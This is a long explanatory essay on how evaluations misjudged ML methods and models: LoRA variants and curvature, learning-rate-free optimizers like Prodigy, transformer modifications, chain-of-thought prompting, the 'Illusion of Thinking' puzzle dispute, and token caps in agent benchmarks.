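Along a direction with curvature λ, a learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step. Above 2/λ, every step ends further from the minimum than it began, and training diverges. The direction with the greatest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all the others, and a method whose greatest curvature is ten times as large should need about a tenth of the learning rate.

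PiSSA and several other variants differ from plain LoRA mainly in the starting values of A and B. PiSSA, for example, fills them with the largest components of W instead of starting B at zero. Any change in A reaches the model multiplied by B, and any change in B multiplied by A, so large starting values make the loss more sensitive to both. Lee and colleagues estimated the greatest curvature at the start of training for five such variants:

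| Variant | Curvature, relative to plain LoRA | Best learning rate, relative to plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times | 18.2 times lower |

Curvature correctly predicts the order of the best learning rates, but not always their proportions. An increase in curvature of up to a hundredfold corresponds to only an eighteenfold drop in the best learning rate, perhaps because the curvature changes once training starts. The explanation also doesn't yet cover variants such as DoRA, which start from the same values as plain LoRA but change the calculation.

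The evidence for parity does not rule out small real differences. PiSSA was up to 1.67 points worse than plain LoRA on maths at ranks of 32 and below, and very slightly better at 128 and above. MiLoRA tended to do better at low ranks. Lee and colleagues kept the learning-rate schedule and the choice of layers fixed, and tuning those might widen the differences between methods. They also name LoRA-One as a possible exception, though they did not test it. LoRA-One sets its starting values from the gradient of the full model, and its inventors reported about 2% better results than plain LoRA after a thorough learning-rate sweep.

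## Optimizers without a learning rate: a negative result that survived re-tuning

A badly chosen learning rate caused many of the errors described so far. Learning-rate-free optimizers are meant to prevent such errors by working out the rate themselves during training. *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* (Defazio and Mishchenko, 2023) reported that its method matched hand-tuned learning rates on more than a dozen problems. *Prodigy* (Mishchenko and Defazio, 2023) improved on that method and came close to the accuracy of hand-tuned Adam. But the inventors ran these evaluations themselves, and *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (2025) noted that nobody had yet compared such methods broadly.

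In a broad comparison published that year, the new methods failed to beat AdamW, the older baseline. They lost first in an unfair test and then, by a much smaller margin, in a far fairer one.

### How Prodigy estimates a step size

Suppose the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the gradient is never longer than G. Theory then gives the best constant learning rate for K steps of gradient descent as D/(G√K), where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. The optimizer can measure gradients as it goes, but nobody knows D before training. Prodigy therefore estimates it:

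estimate of D = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ·(w₀ − wᵢ) / ‖w₀ − w‖

Here w₀ is the starting point, w is the current point, and wᵢ, gᵢ and ηᵢ are the weights, gradient and learning rate at step i.

On a convex loss, this estimate cannot exceed D. If w* is the minimum, convexity implies that gᵢ·(wᵢ − w*) is at least zero, so gᵢ·(w₀ − wᵢ) is at most gᵢ·(w₀ − w*). Multiplying both sides by ηᵢ and summing over the steps turns the left side into the numerator above. The sum of ηᵢgᵢ is the total movement so far, w₀ − w, so the right side is at most ‖w₀ − w‖ times D. Dividing by ‖w₀ − w‖ gives the result.

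On a straight slope with small steps, the estimate is about half the distance covered so far. Prodigy starts from a tiny value, 10⁻⁶, and keeps the largest estimate it has computed, so its steps lengthen as long as the gradients keep pointing the same way. In the version for Adam, the estimate replaces the learning rate α. The guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, so whether the method works on them has to be tested by experiment.

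### Default settings against a tuned baseline

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet et al., 2025) tested seven of these methods on eight workloads from AlgoPerf, the optimizer benchmark. Each workload combines a model, a dataset and a target score. Every optimizer had to use one setting for all eight workloads, and the step limit was based on how many steps AdamW could take in the benchmark's time limit.

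They first ran the candidates with the default values from public code. The baselines were AdamW and NadamW, which adds a modified form of momentum. No candidate beat NadamW on any workload, and only D-Adaptation reached a target, barely doing so on click prediction.

This is weak evidence about the methods, because the baselines' settings came from a large search on these same eight workloads. The candidates also ran with no weight decay and no learning-rate schedule. Kasimbeg and colleagues reasoned that a method that is supposed to handle the learning rate should handle the schedule too. But the Prodigy paper recommends a schedule that decays the rate along a cosine curve, and the D-Adaptation, Mechanic and MoMo papers also recommend schedules. The test therefore left out part of the published method for these four candidates.

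### The same search for both sides

Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for better defaults for the candidates, using the procedure that had produced the baselines' settings. The search covered warm-up, weight decay, Adam's two averaging constants, dropout and label smoothing (which softens the correct answers used in training), plus the learning rate for AdamW and NadamW. They drew 200 settings at random for each of three schedule lengths, shortlisted the three fastest per length, retrained those with five seeds, and kept the best.

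Only Prodigy and Mechanic went through the whole procedure. In a preliminary search at one schedule length, no other candidate had a setting that reached more than two targets. (The team skipped D-Adaptation and another method, DoWG, because they closely resemble methods it did search.) The results for Prodigy changed a great deal:

| Workload and measure | Target | NadamW | Prodigy, defaults | Prodigy, re-tuned |
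|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction, loss (lower is better) | 0.1236 | 0.1235 | 0.1241 | 0.1236 |
| MRI reconstruction, similarity (higher) | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| Images, ResNet-50, error (lower) | 22.6% | 22.6% | 31.7% | 22.3% |
| Images, vision transformer, error (lower) | 22.7% | 21.4% | 25.1% | 20.8% |
| Speech, Conformer, word error (lower) | 8.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech, word error (lower) | 12.0% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 10.3% |
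| Molecules, precision (higher) | 0.281 | 0.253 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Translation, BLEU (higher) | 30.85 | 30.07 | 0.57 | 28.81 |

On the four image and speech workloads, Prodigy had trailed NadamW by 2 to 9 points. After the search, it led on three and was 0.6 points behind on the fourth. In translation, the gap shrank from 29.5 points to 1.3. Prodigy remained well behind on molecules, and its MRI result got slightly worse. It reached five of the eight targets, the same five as NadamW.

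AlgoPerf's score also depends on speed. Each of the eight workloads is worth up to 0.125. An optimizer earns the full amount if it reaches the target faster than all the others, less if it is slower, and nothing if it misses it. The table gives each optimizer's best setting and the two other settings shortlisted at the same schedule length.

| Optimizer | Targets reached | Score | Other two shortlisted settings |
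|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4 | 0.498 | 0.248, 0.125 |
| NadamW | 5 | 0.480 | 0.125, 0.000 |
| Prodigy | 5 | 0.477 | 0.098, 0.091 |
| Mechanic | 4 | 0.469 | 0.242, 0.125 |

AdamW comes first because it was almost the fastest on all four of the targets it reached. But its lead over Prodigy is only 0.021, while settings the search ranked among the best for a single optimizer differ by several tenths. Adding one more optimizer to the pool also put Prodigy marginally ahead of NadamW, so I would not read anything into the order of these four optimizers. A more modest null result survived re-tuning: removing the learning rate gave no detectable advantage in finding one setting that works everywhere.

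### Why the re-tuned comparison is more credible

Both sides now had the same number of trials, which slightly favoured the candidates because their 200 settings covered a space with one fewer dimension. The search took Prodigy from no targets to five, so it could fix a badly configured method. If Prodigy had a large advantage that depended on better settings, the search had a fair chance of revealing it.

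The same reasoning weakens the verdict on some of the other methods. DoG and COCOB reached no targets in the preliminary search. They may be poor optimizers, or the search may have covered the wrong settings, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison of Prodigy with AdamW also has weaknesses. The team chose the settings on the same eight workloads it used for the final scores, so neither optimizer's settings were tested on a new task. The baselines' learning rates came from a sensible range, 0.0001 to 0.05, which reflects years of experience with Adam, and learning-rate-free methods are largely meant to make such experience unnecessary. The scoring also penalizes near misses heavily. Prodigy's near miss of 28.81 in translation earned the same score as its earlier 0.57. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026)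 describes the benchmark's latest round, in which making every target 12% easier moved one version of Muon from sixth place to first.

Separate evidence suggests that Prodigy estimates the learning rate roughly as it should. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Prodigy's effective learning rate peaked very close to 0.001, the default for AdamW at the model size tested. If Prodigy arrives at about the rate an experienced person would have picked, we would expect it to nearly tie with well-tuned AdamW.

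The result also doesn't rule out better methods of the same kind. Schedule-Free AdamW, which keeps the learning rate but needs no decay schedule, reached seven of the eight targets and scored 0.860 against the optimizers above. That score is a rough estimate because it combines runs on different hardware and the optimizer had not gone through the same search. An updated version came first of 13 entries in the 2026 round, and an entry that was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW came second.

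*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) has since combined the two ideas in a method for language models that needs neither a learning rate nor a schedule. In what is again an inventor's own evaluation, the method reached the same loss as the best schedule in 31% less training time on a model with 500 million parameters and 1,000 training tokens per parameter. In runs of 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, its final loss was no better.

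### Is needing to be tuned a defect?

Someone who runs Prodigy with its defaults gets the poor results, regardless of what a search over 600 settings might have found. That is a serious complaint against a method promoted as needing no tuning. But the same argument can be made about any new method, and its best-known version is about changes to the transformer.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published transformer modifications in one codebase. They trained each at around 223 million parameters, with settings taken from T5, an earlier Google model close to their plain transformer baseline. Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did mostly were minor changes (such as a different activation function), added parameters or computation, or were first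 developed in the same codebase.

Unequal tuning would also produce roughly this pattern. A minor change probably leaves the best learning rate about the same, and researchers who invented a method in this codebase probably developed it under similar settings. A more radical idea from elsewhere had neither advantage.

Narang and colleagues switched two modifications, Rezero and Fixup, from the shared optimizer, Adafactor, to Adam after both had done badly, but both still finished behind the baseline. They tried proper tuning on only one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. An eighth of the way through training, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, parts of the design, the model's width and the learning-rate schedule. Only two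 improved on the initial 2.40, and the best reached 2.265.

Re-tuning closed 62% of the gap, which is a lot for a case study meant to show how hard tuning is. But the improvement came from cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarging the model, so part of it came from giving up what made the design distinctive. Twenty-five trials is also few for that many choices. Twenty-five random draws would miss the best 5% of configurations 28% of the time.

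Narang and colleagues defend not re-tuning the rest by arguing that truly useful improvements should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic". They also argue that if sensitivity to settings were the problem, at least a few of the methods should have happened to work well with the settings they were given, but very few did.

The argument from luck is weaker because the settings were not drawn at random. They had been chosen for a model much like the baseline, which put any method that needed different settings at a disadvantage. Established methods aren't hyperparameter-agnostic either. When Dahl and colleagues held four standard optimizers to a single setting, each fell well short of its best on at least one task. The baseline looks easy to use because other people have already tuned it.

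In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a 1.2-billion-parameter model, again without tuning any of them separately. Two were significantly better than the baseline on 12 language tasks after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. One, HybridNorm, broke down at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, shortly after the learning rate peaked. A lower peak might have prevented this, and Zhao and colleagues accept that a different recipe could, but they say that tuning each method separately would bring back the confounding they wanted to remove.

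A search of equal size for every method would remove most of that confounding, as it did for Prodigy. The better reason for not doing it is the compute and time it would take. One run at 3 billion parameters took 16 accelerators about three days, so trying even 20 settings for one modification, one after another, would take about two months.

The paper's title may also be too pessimistic about its own data. Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, mostly without passing the strict test, trained successfully at 3 billion parameters. All seven beat the baseline there by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. For comparison, the standard deviation between baseline seeds at the smaller size was 0.2 points. The larger baseline had only one seed, and an unlucky one would make all seven modifications look better than they are. Still, some of them probably help, and failing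 a strict significance test is poor evidence that they don't.

Whether an idea works without tuning and whether it can work at all are different questions. A developer who can do only one large training run needs to know whether it works without tuning. A trial at someone else's settings can't settle whether it can work at all, which is what a researcher deciding whether to abandon the idea needs to know. Needing to be tuned is a real drawback, but researchers who measure it should report it as such and not conclude that the idea brings no benefit. AlgoPerf has separate rules for the two questions. In its first competition, Distributed Shampoo won under the rules that allowed tuning for each workload, and Schedule-Free AdamW won under the rules that didn't.

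## Language models judged unable to reason: prompts, answer formats and puzzles

Testers can also misjudge finished models. In 2022, large language models seemed bad at reasoning. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks meant to be too hard for them, used a scale on which human experts would score close to 100. The best models averaged less than 20, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). Making models larger had helped with many tasks, but much less with multi-step arithmetic.

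Testers had usually asked models for the answer alone. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write a response. The researchers then returned this text to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer is", and a program extracted the answer from the model's output. They used the first phrase unchanged on 12 datasets, mostly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

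The paper also shows one question under two older kinds of prompt: if Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day, how long will the candy last? Both prompts began with the same eight solved problems. When the examples showed only the answers, the model output "3 days". When they also showed the working, it added 11 and 5 to get 16, then divided by 8 to get the correct answer, 2.

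A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To answer immediately, it has to do both the addition and the division before its first token. If it writes down 16 first, that number becomes part of its input, and only the division is left. Written steps therefore give the model more computation and a place to store intermediate results.

### Before and after

Kojima and colleagues ran most of the tests twice, once with a request for the final answer that specified its format, such as "Yes or No", and once with a request that didn't.

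| Test | Form named: answer alone | Form named: with steps | No form named: answer alone | No form named: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 17.7% | 78.7% | 22.7% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Following three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% | 29.7% | 52.9% |
| Coin after four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% | 53.8% | 87.8% |
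| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 12.7% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% | 72.6% | 64.0% |

The arithmetic gains are large whichever answer format the researchers used. On the coin and StrategyQA tests, guessing would get about half the questions right, so a lack of ability cannot explain scores below 13%. Most replies probably contained no "yes" or "no" that the scoring program could find. With the better answer format, the gain on the coin test shrinks from 79 points to 34, and the gain on StrategyQA disappears.

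The wording of the prompt also mattered. Of 16 phrases tried on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" did best. "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5%, and "It's a beautiful day" reached 13.1%, so adding arbitrary words was not enough. More effort on the old kind of prompt would not have revealed the ability either. When the prompt included eight solved problems showing only the answers, the model scored 33.8% on MultiArith, compared with 93.0% when the same problems also showed the working.

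The earlier scores accurately measured what the model could do without writing down any steps, but they were wrongly read as a limit on reasoning in general. The negative result still held for small models, because writing steps didn't help them. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, repeated one sentence about eating cupcakes until it reached its length limit. Large models still made many mistakes even when they wrote steps. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 57% of the GSM8K questions wrong this way.

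### The hard part of BIG-bench

In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues tried the same remedy on 23 especially difficult tasks, which became known as BIG-Bench Hard. They had selected these by removing every BIG-bench task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, along with tasks that were unsuitable for other reasons (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023).

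"Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them" compared prompts that asked only for answers with prompts that encouraged written steps. It used 23 tasks on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater, an easier standard than an expert. With steps, the code-writing model Codex beat the average rater on 17 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and PaLM on 10, according to the news site Synced (2022). All three improved by at least 10 percentage points. On one task, Web of Lies, models of every size had scored about 50%, no better than guessing. With steps, accuracy rose steeply with model size, so the prompt had caused the apparent failure of scaling.

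*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* gave models worked examples whose reasoning was logically invalid, and these helped almost as much as valid ones. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by getting the models to write out steps, rather than by teaching them how to solve the tasks. This fits Kojima and colleagues' success with no examples at all. The result also means that a right answer after plausible working doesn't prove that the working produced it.

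Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of steps without being asked. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. On the harder tasks the paper introduces as replacements, the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. Models also need written steps less than they did. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that without writing any steps, frontier models succeed half the time on problems that take a person a little over three minutes.

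### Four puzzles and a collapse

In June 2025, the argument started again, this time over models trained to reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested these models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
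| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to n |

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move counted as failure. Most of the tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 25 attempts at each size and a limit of 64,000 tokens, and some also used o3-mini.

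On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, and Claude made its first illegal move as early as move four. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers".

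### The output limit

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. It estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which leaves some room for thinking within the token limit. Thirteen disks need about 82,000, which exceeds it. Failure with 13 or more disks was therefore an artefact of the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes from their revised paper.

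The token limit can't explain the collapse, because eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is only 4% of the budget. An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step of their thinking, which would have used up the budget at seven disks. Lawsen withdrew this after commenters pointed out that the models don't do that, and now suggests that they stop early by choice. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

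Stopping early would produce short move lists, but many of the recorded failures are illegal moves. In Shojaee and colleagues' tests, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports a similar case from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. On a seven-disk puzzle, which needs 127 moves, the model made an illegal move at step 23 and continued to step 63, where its output stated that the puzzle was finished.

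*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. Every answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, in 10 trials per size. It also wrote less per request once the puzzles were too hard for it, which is difficult to explain as an attempt to avoid an overlong answer. Performance was worse when two copies of the model took turns. They had trouble from four disks on, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress. The failures below 13 disks therefore showed a real limitation of the models, but the tests did not identify which one.

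### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible, because the original experiment used a boat that held only three people. Scoring those attempts as failures was an error. Lawsen writes that the models lost marks for recognising that there was no solution, but does not say how often this happened.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too. They reply that their finding stands because performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle with only 11 crossings. That is a fair defence for the models they tested. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boat puzzles, which are solvable for up to three pairs. The early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models and doesn't support a conclusion about reasoning models in general.

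Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This takes little planning, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. Gemini's worst results came with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle, and a test that stopped at five pairs would have missed the easy, larger cases.

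The wording of the Blocks World prompt may have caused a smaller error. Lawsen quotes a version that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding a shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so the models may have wasted effort on a requirement that the simulator didn't check. The prompt in the revised paper omits the word "minimum". Without a comparison of the two wordings, it is impossible to tell how much this mattered.

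### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy", each in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a strong statistical test.

Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can reason through the steps. They compare it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. This is a good reason not to treat the program as proof of reasoning. However, a model that can write the program, even from memory, has access to the method, so not knowing the method can't explain its failure to list the moves.

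That could also explain why giving the models the Hanoi algorithm didn't help, since they probably knew it already. To show that the result was more general, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied there tries legal moves and backtracks from dead ends. The model still has to do nearly all the searching, so the algorithm's failure to help is weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

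Asking for a program measured a different ability, whereas removing the impossible puzzles corrected a faulty measurement. Letting the model write code makes sense when the goal is to solve the puzzle, but testing how long it can follow a procedure without help still requires the list of moves.

### Small errors in long lists

A model that has learned the method could still fail because it makes occasional errors. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a list of m moves is entirely correct with probability pᵐ.

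| Disks | Moves | Flawless lists at 99% accuracy per move | Flawless lists at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right will solve most five-disk puzzles but very few eight-disk ones, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. A sudden drop in the score is therefore not evidence of a sudden drop in reasoning ability.

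*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found support for this explanation. It asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, and a formula that assumes small errors accumulate fitted the decline.

Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. They removed it by setting DeepSeek-R1 to always pick its most probable token, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness restored, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make a mistake when its most probable token is wrong. The short requests to Gemini don't rule out such mistakes either, because one at any stage was enough to spoil the solution.

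The error rate varies by task. Gemini reliably managed about 200 repetitive crossings but failed at 255 Hanoi moves, which require keeping track of a changing position. Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude, which got past move 100 with 10 disks, sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate could produce this by chance, but would not usually do so. Either way, accumulating errors are a limitation, since a careful solver would check the position and correct them, but they don't justify the conclusion that the models can't reason.

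### Results from 2026

Newer models can solve harder versions of these puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on nine tasks of increasing difficulty and still required valid solutions. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest on most of the tasks, typically to the fifth or sixth level, closely followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, usually failed between the first and third levels on tasks with many constraints or planning steps. The models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi and failed earlier on Checker Jumping and Rubik's Cube.

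*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for two more recent frontier models, Sol and Opus, on a different artificial task. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127 steps. At 255 steps, Sol solved one and Opus none. All of those requests ran to completion, so cut-off answers don't explain the failures. When the models could write, run and revise code, 44 of 50 answers were right.

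## AI agents judged incapable when stopped too early

A model works as an *agent* when it writes code, runs it and revises it. To evaluate an agent, testers give it a task, such as repairing a program, and a scaffold that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The model reads each result and issues its next command until it submits an answer or reaches a cap on tokens, turns, time or money. Testers usually record a run that reaches the cap as a failure, so an agent that was two commands from finishing gets the same zero as one that was nowhere near a solution.

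### Late successes on cyber tasks

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the usual caps on tokens and turns were too low for recent models. AISI and the security company Irregular each reran part of their private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

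The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Larger budgets also helped older models, but not as much as newer ones. Until recently, many models levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a low cap made little difference to their scores. The same cap can make newer models look less capable than they are.

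The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. For example, AISI says a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50-million cap cost around $10, which adds up over many tasks and repeats. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

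### Larger budgets on other benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work beyond cyber tasks. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks and added earlier data from two cyber benchmarks.

They made three simple changes to the usual set-up. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. They added *context compaction*, which summarizes older parts of the conversation once the conversation passes 130,000 tokens, so that a run can continue past the limit on how much text the model can read at once. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers, and ended the run if three in a row were equivalent. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been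 saved.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
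| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because they are measured from a token budget at the top of the typical range. For TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

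The amount of work an agent can do also grows more slowly than its token budget. Published limits for SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Five times as many turns took 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the model rereads the growing conversation at every turn and those tokens count too.

The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The test used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to less than two problems, and it varied widely between models. The newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training.

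On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the improvement came from extra guesses, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer, who can run tests, but much less so for someone asking an expert question. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't succeed by trying each option. They also found that counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks.

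Whether a performance curve is flat can depend on how the tokens are spent. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped, but when the researchers split the same total budget into ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one beat the median score of 0.38 was 78%, compared with 50% for one long attempt. A user who received ten different pieces of medical advice would still need a way to pick a good one.

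McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had levelled off by measuring its rise over the last doubling of the budget and converting this to points per tenfold increase in budget. They counted anything under 1 point as weak growth. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. But the threshold is very low. With 86 tasks run five times each, a TerminalBench curve counts as still rising if two of the 430 runs first succeed in the second half of the budget, and on FrontierMath one run out of 60 is enough.

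Readers of published scores often can't make even this rough check. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements, and 42 gave no token budget.

### How the cap changes the measured pace of progress

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI uses the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On its short cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

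The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate also held over the past year, a 60% steeper trend would mean that horizons doubled about every 2.9 months.

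A fixed token cap makes progress look slower because longer tasks need more tokens. For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a human would take with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. The number of tokens rose as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person sixty times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that only newer models could have solved. One simulated exercise, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, a completion score would have shown no progress because every model would have failed.

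McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks more reliably, while reductions in token use were less consistent. AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. It has not yet published the full analysis behind that figure or the relationship between tokens and task length. The rate of progress also depends on the token budget, so someone limited to 2.5 million tokens per task will see the slower trend rather than the steeper one.

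### A simple scaffold and the best one

More tokens help only if the scaffold lets the model use them well. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in a deliberately simple scaffold to forecast the performance of future agents. The scaffold had two command shells and a file editor, with caps of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model.

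The best scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or more compute. Many were also tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for finding the bug and writing a test. Some of the 29-point gap therefore comes from the designers' knowledge of this kind of task, and some is probably luck, since the top score was picked from many public entries. Even so, 33% was far below what the model could do with a scaffold that any user could have built.

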